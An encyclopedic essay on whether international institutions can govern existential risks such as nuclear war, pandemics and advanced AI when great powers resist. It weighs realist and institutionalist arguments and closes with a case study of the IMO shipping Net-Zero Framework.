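# Whether global governance of existential risks can work against the interests of great powers

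## The question and the terms it needs

Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples of dangers that could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently and drastically worse off. Because the harm would cross every border, governments have tried to manage some of these dangers together through treaties, inspection agencies and the United Nations. These arrangements depend on states' consent. The states whose consent matters most are often those with the most to lose from strict rules, because they own the largest nuclear arsenals and host the leading AI companies. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether global governance can reduce these risks when the strongest states resist it.

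The sceptics start from the fact that an international organisation has no army and little money of its own. Its strongest members supply much of what it needs, and they can leave with less harm to themselves than other members can. Stephen (2018), in *Will International Institutions Fail Again?*, argued that institutions need a minimum of agreement among their most powerful members to function, and that in many institutions this agreement was shrinking. The sceptics' argument is especially strong for existential risk, because if the state that creates most of a danger stays outside the rule, compliance by every other state may reduce the danger very little.

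Their opponents point to the other 190 or so states. Most of these cannot ignore international rules without serious consequences, and each one that never builds a nuclear weapon is one fewer source of catastrophe. Great powers also sometimes accept limits on themselves. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, grants that the major powers now breach even basic norms such as territorial integrity. Kahler concludes that any repaired or new order will have to come from regional institutions, from networks of officials, companies and campaigners, and from middle powers, rather than from the major powers. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot defy the great powers alone. The two camps correspond loosely to realism and institutionalism, rival schools of international relations.

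### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey written in 2019, distinguishes this from a global catastrophic risk, which could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors could never recover. Rhodes and Kemp suggest the collapse of global civilisation as a lower bound for existential risk, because nobody knows how a collapse would unfold in a world that still had weapons of mass destruction.

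Global governance means the treaties, organisations, courts and shared rules that states use to manage common problems without a world government. According to Project Syndicate's *The future of power*, it already exists in fields as different as civil aviation, ocean dumping and nuclear proliferation. Rhodes and Kemp use the term more broadly to include scientists, companies and campaign groups. This broader definition is hard to avoid for some hazards, such as super-volcanic eruptions, where networks of volcanologists do most of the world's joint work.

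A great power is a state strong enough to defy most international rules and bear the consequences. Those consequences vary by issue, so a state can be a great power on some issues and not on others. Today the United States and China meet the definition on every issue. Other states meet it only on some. Russia's nuclear arsenal, for example, gives it influence in arms control that it lacks in AI.

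So does another kind of strength, the ability to stop a rule from working among everyone else. In trade, the United States has much of the first and less of the second. The Trump administration began a tariff war in 2025, but Kahler notes that the country accounts for a smaller share of world trade than many Americans believe. Most of the disruption fell on trade between the United States and China, and the rest of the world sped up new trade agreements instead of copying the tariffs. Solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, is different. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a non-binding decision against large-scale projects. The United States is not a party, and Rhodes and Kemp count it among the most credible potential developers of the technology, so a moratorium without it leaves a large gap.

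Acquiescence is a great power's willingness to let a rule operate, whether or not the power supports or joins it. The United States has met this low bar with the biodiversity convention, which it has never ratified but which has operated among its parties for over thirty years. *The future of power* makes the much stronger claim that global institutions require the leadership of great powers. Stephen's minimum of agreement lies somewhere between the two.

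The low bar could make the acquiescence view untestable, because whenever a rule works, a defender can say that the great powers must have let it work. Evidence of a great power's attitude therefore has to come from something other than the outcome, such as that power's votes, threats or decisions to cut funding.

In this dispute, a rule goes against a great power's interests when its government judges that it would lose more from the rule than it would gain. No state has an interest in human extinction, so in one sense a rule that prevents it serves everyone. When a great power resists such a rule, it is usually because it would have to give up money, military advantage or freedom of action. It may think the danger is small, or expect a rival to cheat.

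### Three tests

Saying that governance "operates" without a great power's support could mean that a rule binds the great power itself, that it binds other states, or that it lowers the total risk. The same rule can do one of these without doing the others. For instance, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds other states far more tightly than it binds the great powers, since it bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons while five keep theirs.

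A rule can also bind a great power without much reducing the risk. After the United States tried to use weather as a weapon in the Vietnam War, governments agreed in 1976 on a convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. Rhodes and Kemp report that American research in the field had declined sharply by 1979, and they think the convention was probably responsible. The timing fits, though it does not exclude other causes. But the convention covers only military or hostile uses, and its preamble describes peaceful uses favourably. Most plausible uses of solar geoengineering are civilian, so the convention does little about the risk that a government might harm its neighbours by cooling the planet.

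Asteroid defence is the reverse case, since it lowers a risk without binding any state. A UN committee on outer space set up the International Asteroid Warning Network, which pools observations, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, which brings space agencies together to advise on deflection. Neither can give orders to states, yet astronomers have found more than 96 per cent of the asteroids wider than a kilometre, the size that could threaten civilisation, according to Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025).

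The warning system had its first real test in January 2025, when astronomers estimated that the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The UN notified every member state because the estimate exceeded the 1 per cent threshold for an international alert. The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent, then fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February with more observations. Cataloguing asteroids can give governments years to deflect one that threatens Earth. NASA demonstrated a method for doing so in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes.

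The asteroid example shows that governance can reduce a risk without binding anyone. NASA funds some of the most important asteroid work, and no great power had anything to lose from it, so we can't conclude from this example that governance can reduce a risk in harder cases, where a great power objects.

For existential risk, the total ultimately matters most. The remaining risk, meaning the share of the original risk left once a rule has had its effect, depends heavily on where the danger comes from. Binding forty-eight of fifty states reduces the risk a great deal if any of the fifty could set off the catastrophe, but only a little if one exempt state produces nearly all the danger.

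### Compliance, effectiveness and the selection effect

A state complies with a rule when its behaviour matches the rule, whatever the reason. Effectiveness is the change in behaviour or risk that the rule causes. Defenders of international law often cite states' high rate of compliance, but this is limited evidence of effectiveness, because a state can comply with a rule that requires only what it would have done anyway.

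*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) uses whaling to distinguish compliance from effectiveness. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. Actual compliance may have been lower, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. The risk of such cheating is the usual argument for verification, meaning the inspections, monitoring and data that parties use to check that others keep a rule.

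States can also comply with a treaty by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet Union collapsed, their pollution fell, which put the successor states in perfect compliance with many environmental treaties, even though the treaties had caused none of the reduction.

Speed limits are the opposite case. Most drivers break them but still drive more slowly than they would without them. Montana came close to running an experiment on this when it replaced its daytime limit with a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent, many of them visitors from other states. The old limit had evidently slowed some drivers, even if most drove according to informal habits.

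Judging a rule's effectiveness therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Raustiala prefers to look for changes in behaviour rather than whether the underlying problem went away, because too many other causes affect the problem. There is hardly an alternative for existential risks, since nobody can count extinctions before and after a treaty. However, a change in behaviour is only a proxy for progress on the problem. The convention on environmental modification may well have changed what American researchers did, but it left most of the geoengineering problem untouched.

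A selection effect also complicates the comparison. States mainly join treaties they would have obeyed anyway, which distorts any inference from how well they obey. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, directed this objection at scholars who had found that states generally kept their agreements with little enforcement, and who had concluded that advice and persuasion mattered more than punishment. They compared this inference to that of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds equally few in two districts though one has cut rehearsals by three quarters, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music, from Mahler to Haydn.

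The board member failed to measure how difficult the music was. For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call depth of cooperation, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They illustrated its importance with a model in which two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other restores its high tariffs for some number of periods. A threat of two such periods is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent. With deeper cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty, and past a cut of about 37 per cent even the threat of permanent retaliation is too weak to prevent cheating. These figures are specific to the model, but the pattern matters here because the rules that great powers resist tend to be deep ones, and a long record of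 compliance with shallow treaties is little evidence that states would comply with deep ones.

Scholars disagree about how far selection undermines the evidence that treaties constrain states. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) re-examined political scientist Beth Simmons's earlier study of a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty. She asked whether states complied because the commitment compelled them or because of the conditions that had led them to sign. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted that selection was a problem but disputed von Stein's conclusions, arguing that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. That seems right, because a state already inclined to obey may obey more once it has signed. Neither evidence of screening nor a high rate of compliance can therefore establish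 by itself whether a treaty has an effect.

### The main risks and their institutions

The institutions in the table come mostly from Rhodes and Kemp's 2019 survey, with later evidence on pandemics and asteroids.

| Risk | Chief institution | Enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | International Atomic Energy Agency, backed by the UN Security Council | The agency inspects but cannot punish; the Council can impose sanctions, subject to veto |
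| Engineered pandemics | Biological Weapons Convention; World Health Organization for outbreaks of any origin | None of their own; the convention lacks a verification system |
| Advanced AI | No global regulator | None |
| Extreme climate change | UN Framework Convention on Climate Change and its Paris Agreement | Weak compliance procedures, no penalties |
| Asteroids | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, with its warning and advisory groups | None; they warn and advise |

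Scholars dispute whether climate change is an existential risk. Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, treat it as one of the biggest risks facing humanity, but a catastrophic risk need not be an existential one. The classification depends largely on whether extreme warming could cause civilisation to collapse worldwide, and whether that collapse would be permanent. Someone who accepts Rhodes and Kemp's lower bound can include climate change as a possible cause of collapse, while someone who requires a plausible route to extinction may leave it out. Either way, few international institutions deal with the most extreme climate risks. Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape observe in *A system under stress* that a 1 per cent chance of an asteroid strike triggers a coordinated international response, but that nothing comparable exists for the possible collapse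 of the Atlantic Ocean's main system of currents, which they consider far more likely.

Technical difficulty alone does not explain the weakness in the biological row. In 2019 the Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people, whereas the organisation overseeing the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff, an inspection system and a yearly budget of around €70 million. Health rules fill little of the gap. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* describes the existing tools for monitoring pandemic preparedness as mostly voluntary or reliant on states' self-reports, which governments can manipulate.

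Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that no international law directly governed the development of highly capable AI systems. States have discussed the issue at length since then but have not created a global body that can compel a developer or a government to stop. Mineur and colleagues report the political scientist Denise Garcia's judgement that diplomacy and regulation move too slowly, and in too many separate forums, to keep up with the spread of AI into military command.

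The Security Council is the only body in the table that can impose penalties on a state that refuses to cooperate. Each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions.

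## The argument that institutions need great-power acquiescence

Sceptics see the veto as one instance of a general pattern, in which international rules hold only as far as the strongest states allow. Their argument has three premises:

1. No authority stands above states, so only other states can make a state obey an international rule.
2. Enforcement therefore depends on states with the means to enforce, such as large markets, aid budgets and armed forces.
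3. The great powers have most of those means, and they can withstand any punishment that the rest could impose.

Sceptics conclude that an institution works only where the great powers acquiesce in it. Their premises support the claim that nobody can force a great power to keep a rule. But they don't rule out a great power voluntarily keeping a burdensome rule to get the same restraint from a rival. They also don't show that the rule would fail among other states, because a group of middle powers with large markets might enforce it. Most of the dispute concerns these two gaps in the argument.

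### Mearsheimer against Keohane and Martin

The best-known realist version of this argument is Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994). Mearsheimer thought Western governments were wrong to hope that bodies such as NATO and the European Community would keep Europe peaceful after the Cold War. He assumes that no government stands above states, that every state can do others some military harm, and that no state can be sure of another's intentions. He also assumes that states want above all to survive and plan for it more or less rationally. Together, these assumptions give states reason to fear each other and to seek as much relative power as they can get.

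States can still cooperate in such a world. Mearsheimer cites the arms control agreements of the Cold War, for example. But he thinks two worries limit cooperation. States worry that a partner will cheat, which is especially dangerous in military matters because a state that secretly breaks an agreement may gain enough to defeat its partner outright. They also worry about relative gains. A state may refuse a deal that would benefit it if a rival would benefit more, since the rival could turn the difference into military strength.

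On this view, the most powerful states write the rules to preserve or increase their share of power, and the rules have no independent effect on what states do. Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he describes it as an American tool for managing power against the Soviet Union and attributes Europe's stability to the balance between the two blocs.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accept more of this argument than the sharp tone of their reply suggests. They too treat states as self-interested, agree that nobody can enforce agreements from above, and expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. But they deny that institutions therefore add nothing. An institution can show each state what the others are doing, make promises more credible and make agreements easier to negotiate. It can also make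 one deal the obvious choice when states can't settle on one of several acceptable deals. Better information matters for security because states tend to plan for the worst when they know little about their rivals, and can show some restraint when they know more.

Information alone can change whether a state expects to benefit from breaking a rule. Suppose a state would gain 10 units by secretly breaking a rule and lose 12 if other states found out. If it expects a 50 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is 6, so it is better off cheating. If inspectors raise that chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss rises to 10.8 and exceeds the gain, even though no state has become stronger. A great power that would lose only 5 if caught would still benefit from cheating even if detection were certain. If its main reason to cheat was fear of a rival, inspections could still restrain it by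 showing that the rival is keeping the rule.

Institutionalists find the problem of relative gains harder to answer. Mearsheimer cites studies in which even friendly governments were troubled by the division of gains rather than by cheating. One of them, by Michael Mastanduno, found that this concern shaped American policy towards Japan on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Keohane and Martin admit that early institutionalist work paid too little attention to the problem, but reply that its importance varies. They rely on Duncan Snidal's finding that relative gains are unlikely to have much effect when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. This is more reassuring about trade among many countries than about an arms race between two. The absolute gain from preventing an existential catastrophe is enormous, which should make governments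 less concerned about relative gains, but only if they believe the danger is real.

Keohane and Martin also cite Ronald Mitchell's finding that international rules on the kinds of tanks ships may use greatly reduced deliberate discharges of oil at sea. Their other case is the Falklands War, during which Britain obtained sanctions against Argentina from its European Community partners, partly because the Community linked the issue to a dispute over budget contributions. American support came only after the war had broken out, and Japan at first refused. These cases are reasonable evidence that institutions affect behaviour, but weak evidence about great-power opposition, because in neither case, as Keohane and Martin tell it, did an institution overcome a great power determined to stop it.

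### The participation condition

A simple inequality separates what the two sides disagree about from what they don't. The participation condition is the requirement that joining a rule leaves a state no worse off than staying out. Let *b* be the state's benefit from joining, *c* its cost, and *p* its loss from staying out, for example in trade, aid or reputation. A state that joins ends up with *b* − *c*. One that stays out ends up with −*p*. It therefore joins if

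*b* − *c* ≥ −*p*

Suppose every state that joins a rule gains 4 and loses 10, for a net loss of 6. Neither a great power nor a small state likes the rule, but a great power that would lose only 2 by staying out does so, while a small state that would lose 8 by staying out joins.

The same inequality supports both the argument and the counterargument, and both can be right about the same treaty. Sceptics conclude that the rule fails to bind the state that matters most, because *p* is small for a great power. Their opponents reply that most states are small and have a large *p*, so the rule binds nearly every state.

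Under the inequality, a state will accept a cost of at most *b* + *p*, which is 6 for the great power and 12 for the small state. Negotiators could bring the great power in by cutting the cost from 10 to 6, raising the benefit from 4 to 8, or raising the loss for staying out from 2 to 6. Cutting the cost is often easiest, but it tends to produce what Downs and colleagues would call a shallow treaty.

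A great power's refusal can also lead other states to refuse. Suppose 5 of the 8 units the small state would lose by staying out are penalties the great power would impose, such as lost access to its market. If the great power opposes the rule and drops those penalties, the small state's *p* falls to 3 and it stays out too. The refusal may also reduce *b*, because a rule is worth less to its members when the largest source of danger ignores it. With *p* still at 8, the small state would leave once *b* fell below 2. The sceptics' broader claim that a rule fails for everyone when a great power opposes it therefore depends on who would punish states that stay out and how much the remaining members gain from each other's restraint.

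If other states' restraint makes the whole world safer, a state enjoys that safety whether or not it joins, so the benefit of joining, *b*, should include only what its own participation adds. That is very little for most small states, but it may be a lot for a great power that causes much of the danger, especially if a rival offers restraint in return. A great power is therefore not always the least willing participant, which may be part of why the superpowers signed arms control agreements.

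### Drezner's four outcomes

The political scientist Daniel Drezner turned the sceptics' argument into a theory of which rules succeed. His *All Politics Is Global* (2007) argues that regulation of the world economy is effective when the great powers agree on it, and fragmented or ineffective when they don't. He measured power by the size of a government's internal market, because foreign firms will accept a good deal of regulation to keep selling in a large one. By that measure, the great powers in 2007 were the United States and the European Union. In a review of the book, Bach (2007) quotes its central claim that a "bargaining core" among the great powers is necessary and sufficient for effective global governance. A bargaining core is a set of possible deals that each power prefers to having no deal.

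Whether such a core exists depends largely on adjustment costs (*c* in the participation condition), which are the losses a great power would bear by changing its existing rules. Drezner's essay *The Persistent Power of the State in the Global Economy*, which summarises the book, traces these costs to domestic politics. A firm that can move abroad or change its business may do so when a new standard hurts it. Farmers and others who can't easily leave their trade lobby instead. Drezner therefore expects agreement to be hardest on the regulation of land, labour and consumer products, where the affected groups are least mobile.

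Other states influence what form the result takes. The Internet Governance Project's *Drezner muffs Internet governance* (2007), a mostly critical review, gives the conditions for the four outcomes clearly:

| Great powers | Other states | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Mostly willing | Harmonised standards | Technical management of the Internet |
| Agree | Resist | Club standards | Financial codes after the crises of the 1990s |
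| Disagree | Line up behind one or the other | Rival standards | Genetically modified crops |
| Disagree | Hold widely different views | Sham standards | Regulation of Internet content |

Drezner finds that the United States and the European Union both expected large benefits and low adjustment costs from coordinating on the technical side of the Internet. They could even leave its management to private bodies. In financial regulation, both powers wanted stricter codes, but banks in developing countries would have paid heavily to meet them. The two powers had trouble getting their way in the established financial institutions, where members expected to decide by consensus, so they set the standards through a smaller body, the Financial Stability Forum.

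American and European rules on genetically modified crops diverged from the start, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups on each side had strong reasons to defend their own. Each power promoted its rules in forums that favoured it, but neither persuaded the other, and the remaining countries split between them. On Internet content, governments had no common ground. Each used national controls to protect its own view of privacy and free speech, and the global principles they agreed on were too vague to enforce.

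The Internet Governance Project judged that Drezner's model works 75 to 80 per cent of the time but fails on the Internet. Drezner credits the success of TCP/IP, the rules that let computers exchange data, to agreement between America and Europe. According to the Project, European governments opposed TCP/IP and the American government was divided, with its Commerce Department promoting a competing standard. Drezner's typology would then predict rival standards, but the whole world adopted TCP/IP because its software worked better and each new user made the network more useful to the others. Europe later disagreed with the United States over ICANN, which manages Internet addresses and domain names, but did not build a rival system.

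If the Project's account of the history is right, agreement among the great powers was not necessary in this case. Leaving a single worldwide network would have been so damaging that *p* was high even for a great power. Rules against existential risks rarely have this advantage. For example, a state that stays outside an arms treaty keeps its weapons, which work as well as before.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying Drezner's theory to existential risk. Bach points out that it rests on a few cases spanning twenty or thirty years, all of which were still developing. The theory also concerns markets, where two large economies can make their standards attractive to everyone else. The claim that great-power agreement is sufficient looks especially doubtful outside markets. Two governments could sincerely agree to ban a weapon and still fail because neither could verify the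 other's compliance, or because a third state built it.

### What would count against the argument

The argument predicts nothing if sceptics infer both a great power's acquiescence and its interests from the outcome. Whether a rule serves the power's interests then depends, by definition, on whether the power accepts it.

Keohane and Martin make a similar charge against Mearsheimer, writing that realists fall back on "post hoc and ad hoc qualifications" when the facts don't fit. Their strongest evidence is two forecasts from 1990, when Mearsheimer wrote that NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and that the European Community was likely to grow weaker. By 1995 both organizations were expanding. Mearsheimer's 1994 article makes the vaguer claim that institutions have minimal influence on state behaviour, which is much harder to refute.

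The failed forecasts weaken the acquiescence argument less than they weaken Mearsheimer's broader realism. The United States, NATO's strongest member, chose to keep the alliance, so NATO's survival is no evidence of how an institution fares when a great power wants it gone. Institutionalists can also avoid refutation. Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions sometimes matter, so they can say that a weak institution, such as the International Energy Agency in the oil crisis of 1979, is no evidence against them.

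Drezner's theory is easier to test. A researcher can estimate adjustment costs before negotiations begin, and a claim that agreement is both necessary and sufficient can be disproved in two ways. But interests were hard to identify in the case that Drezner himself treated as a possible exception. Campaigners wanted poor countries to have cheap AIDS drugs despite the World Trade Organization's patent rules, and in 2001 governments adopted the Doha Declaration, which allowed flexibility for public health. Drezner replied that the United States and the European Union later narrowed the exception, and that the United States wrote stricter patent rules into bilateral trade deals. According to the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, who debated Drezner in print, Drezner also attributed the original concession to a changed view of security inside the American government. Raustiala was not fully persuaded.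 If campaigning helped change that view, American interests were partly a result of the process they were supposed to explain.

Ann Florini pressed this point in the same debate, denying that a state has a fixed interest in any given issue. A handful of large American companies had persuaded trade officials to pursue patent protection. After public protest, the drug companies dropped their case against South Africa and cut prices. State interests are also disputed outside commerce. Ruggie (1995), in another reply to Mearsheimer, describes how American policymakers pursued institutional aims after the Second World War, including the United Nations and NATO, against the opposition of realists at home, who also wanted to protect American interests but disagreed about what they were.

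Once a great power's votes, threats or funding decisions have shown its position in advance, two kinds of observation would count against the argument:

- Other states change their behaviour at real cost to themselves, under a rule that a great power is still trying to stop. This would refute the claim that such rules fail for everyone.
- A great power gives up something it had openly tried to keep, because of the rule and without being paid for it. This would refute the claim that rules can't bind great powers against their will.

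Signatures alone, even on a treaty concluded over great-power objections, would satisfy neither condition. Minor concessions are not enough either, because a government that gives up something it hardly values acts only slightly against its interests. Jeremy Rabkin, a law professor who broadly agreed with Drezner, observed in 2007 that the United States had amended its policies every time the World Trade Organization ruled against it. He argued that this was because the country was rarely very committed to those policies.

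A great power that dislikes a rule but does not try to stop it is harder to classify. Calling this acquiescence makes the sceptics right almost automatically. It seems better to ask why the power held back. If it was indifferent, the sceptics' account holds. If it held back because it would have lost allies or trade by obstructing the rule, then other states' commitment to the rule constrained it, which is much closer to the institutionalist view.

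Keohane and Martin suggest looking for periods in which the distribution of power changed quickly while institutions stayed much the same. If states' behaviour changed as soon as power shifted, the institutions probably had little effect. A long delay would suggest that they had some independent effect. Keohane and Martin admit that a clean experiment is impossible because other conditions always change while an institution is changing.

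### Shrinking agreement among the great powers

The distribution of power has changed greatly over the last two decades. Before this change, Drezner forecast in a later contribution to the Cato Unbound debate that a larger number of great powers would create more new forums and move between them more often. He thought this might do some good, because organisations would have to compete for members and like-minded states could cooperate without the rest. But he expected it to fail on problems that need wider cooperation, and he named global warming and pandemic prevention as problems on which the great powers did not agree.

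Eight years later, *Global Governance and Power Politics* (2015) took up the same worry, arguing that no number of new institutions can replace a consensus among the most powerful states on the basic rules of world affairs. At the time, scholars still disagreed about whether such a consensus was disappearing. Some thought that China, India and Brazil were coming to accept the existing arrangements. The essay draws on Robert Gilpin, an earlier realist, rather than defending Mearsheimer's position. Gilpin thought that institutions tend to reflect relative power but also influence behaviour in their own right.

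More recent work is more pessimistic about reaching agreement. *The Institutional Dynamics of Global Governance in Hard Times* (Faude and Karlsrud, 2025) argues that the normative consensus behind American leadership after the Cold War has disappeared. More countries with more varied interests now have to agree, and nationalist populism has made governments less willing to compromise on sovereignty. Formal organisations adapt slowly because changing their rules usually takes consensus or a very large majority. In 2024 the UN Security Council held a record number of meetings but passed fewer resolutions than in any year since 1991. The number of resolutions is a crude measure because some matter far more than others, but this is the pattern one would expect from a divided Council.

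Some forecasts go beyond deadlock. *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025), from the US National Defense University's press, predicts that much of the world will split into blocs around the great powers, with opposing norms, rules and institutions. In Drezner's terms, this would be a world of rival standards.

Agreement has declined and formal institutions have stalled, which fits the acquiescence argument but does not prove it. Faude and Karlsrud also blame frequent crises and problems, such as climate change, that require governments to change how their own firms and citizens behave. Both would strain institutions even if the great powers got on well.

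Scholars disagree about what is replacing the stalled organisations. Faude and Karlsrud describe a spread of cheaper and more flexible arrangements, including the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies, and Gavi, a public-private partnership for vaccines. Optimists see these as a useful adaptation that fills gaps and gives non-Western states more influence, while pessimists think they let powerful states bypass rules that might constrain them. But even the optimists concede that such arrangements are poorly suited to problems where states have strong reasons to cheat, disagree sharply about who should gain, and can hide their actions. Secret weapons programmes, including biological ones, have all these features.

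## How a great power blocks a rule

A great power can stop or weaken an international rule in five main ways. It can veto the rule where it has that right, refuse to accept it or later withdraw, withhold funding, press other states to change their votes, or break the rule and accept the consequences. Governments often combine several methods. Each relies on a different asset, such as a seat on a council, a share of a budget or a large market, so each fails under different conditions.

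### The veto and the consensus requirement

Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the Security Council's fifteen members one vote. Procedural decisions need any nine votes. All other decisions need nine votes including those of the permanent members, so one permanent member can veto a resolution that the other fourteen members support. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto, so a permanent member can show disapproval without blocking the resolution. Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain, but only on resolutions about peaceful settlement, so a permanent member can veto sanctions against itself.

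Under Article 108, an amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A single permanent member could therefore block an amendment abolishing the veto, even if the other 192 UN members ratified it. Article 109, which allows a special conference to review the Charter, requires the same ratification for any change the conference recommends.

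The permanent members have given way on a smaller reform. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by 1965. They probably gave in because they were competing for the goodwill of dozens of newly independent states. The enlargement diluted their influence slightly and left the veto intact.

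The veto applies only in the Security Council. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Five days later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but it could only recommend that Russia withdraw.

Bodies that decide by consensus give every member, including small states, something close to a veto. Since 2009, Pakistan has held up talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on a treaty to end the production of nuclear bomb material. Supporters of a rule can sometimes get around a block by moving to another forum. When India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the same conference in 1996, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

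### Staying out, leaving and withholding money

The test ban then faced a different obstacle, because its negotiators had let any one of 44 named states hold it up. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and this one takes effect only when all 44 have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

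Staying out of a treaty is a less effective way to block it when the conditions for entry into force are looser. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 states, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced about 36 per cent, rejected the protocol in 2001. The others could still reach the threshold, but only with Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position. Russia ratified in 2004 and the protocol took effect the next year. The United States failed to stop the rule, but its own emissions were not covered.

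A state that leaves a treaty usually has to give notice and loses its vote on later decisions. It can instead stay and stop paying. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the US government to cut off its contributions, which were 22 per cent of the budget. UNESCO cut programmes and staff, but Palestine remained a member, and in 2013 the United States lost its vote because of its arrears.

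Withholding money does the most damage where a rule depends on expensive work such as inspections or disease surveillance. A simple prohibition costs almost nothing to keep in force. Other donors can also replace the lost money, and a rival great power may do so to gain influence.

### Pressing other states and ignoring the rule

When a body decides by majority vote, a great power can threaten or reward the other voters. A threat of tariffs, for example, raises the cost of supporting a rule, even for a state that would benefit from the rule. The United States has used a related method against individuals by sanctioning officials of the International Criminal Court.

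Threats don't always work. In December 2017, President Trump suggested that countries could lose American aid if they voted for a UN General Assembly resolution criticising American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions. A government that doubts a threat, or that would suffer politically at home for yielding, may still vote as it had planned.

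A great power can also break a rule. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Open defiance like this leaves the rule in force for everyone else and gives critics a judgment to cite.

A great power can break a rule in secret and avoid criticism until it is found out. The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then expanded its biological weapons programme under cover of a civilian agency called Biopreparat. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a military site in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention had no inspectors who could check their claim. The Russian government admitted the truth only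 in 1992.

### The Net-Zero Framework for shipping

A great power used several of these means in a recent dispute at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, and there are recorded votes from before and after it intervened. Shipping produces about 3 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, which is not in itself an existential risk, but the dispute shows how a great power can block a rule.

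In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a non-binding goal of net-zero emissions from international shipping by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was supposed to make that goal enforceable. It would have limited the greenhouse gases that a ship's fuel could emit per unit of energy, with an easier and a harder target. The easier target required a cut of 4 per cent in 2028, rising to 30 per cent by 2035, and the harder one required a cut of 17 per cent, rising to 43 per cent (Gabbatiss 2025, *Q&A*). A ship that missed the easier target would pay $380 for each tonne of excess emissions or buy credits from cleaner ships. A ship that met only the easier target would pay $100 a tonne. The payments would go into a fund for cleaner fuels and for poorer countries.

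The framework was already a compromise. More than 60 countries had backed a flat levy on every tonne of emissions, but negotiators dropped it to seek wider agreement. Researchers at University College London estimated that the framework would cut emissions only 10 per cent below their 2008 level by 2030, short of the IMO's goal of at least 20 per cent.

The American delegation walked out of the talks in April 2025 and urged others to follow, but the talks continued. Saudi Arabia then called for a vote, and the framework was approved by 63 votes to 16, with 25 abstentions. China, India, Brazil and the European Union's members voted in favour. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against, and Pacific island states abstained because they thought the deal was too weak. A simple majority was enough at this stage, according to UCL (2025).

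Staying out of the framework would not have protected American shipowners for long. The treaty it would have amended, MARPOL, requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. An American ship calling at Rotterdam would therefore have had to meet the standard even if the United States had stayed out. This gave the United States a strong reason to stop the rule before it was adopted.

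After approval, the best remaining place to stop the amendment was the vote on formal adoption. Adoption was a harder step than approval and was expected to take two thirds of the votes, according to Herbert's *MEPC ES2 Meeting Brief*. Under MARPOL's usual procedure, an adopted amendment takes effect automatically unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

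In August 2025, four American cabinet members declared in a joint statement that the United States would not accept any environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). Just before the October meeting, the government set out the penalties it was considering for the framework's supporters. These included limits on port access, visa restrictions, sanctions and port fees, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*.

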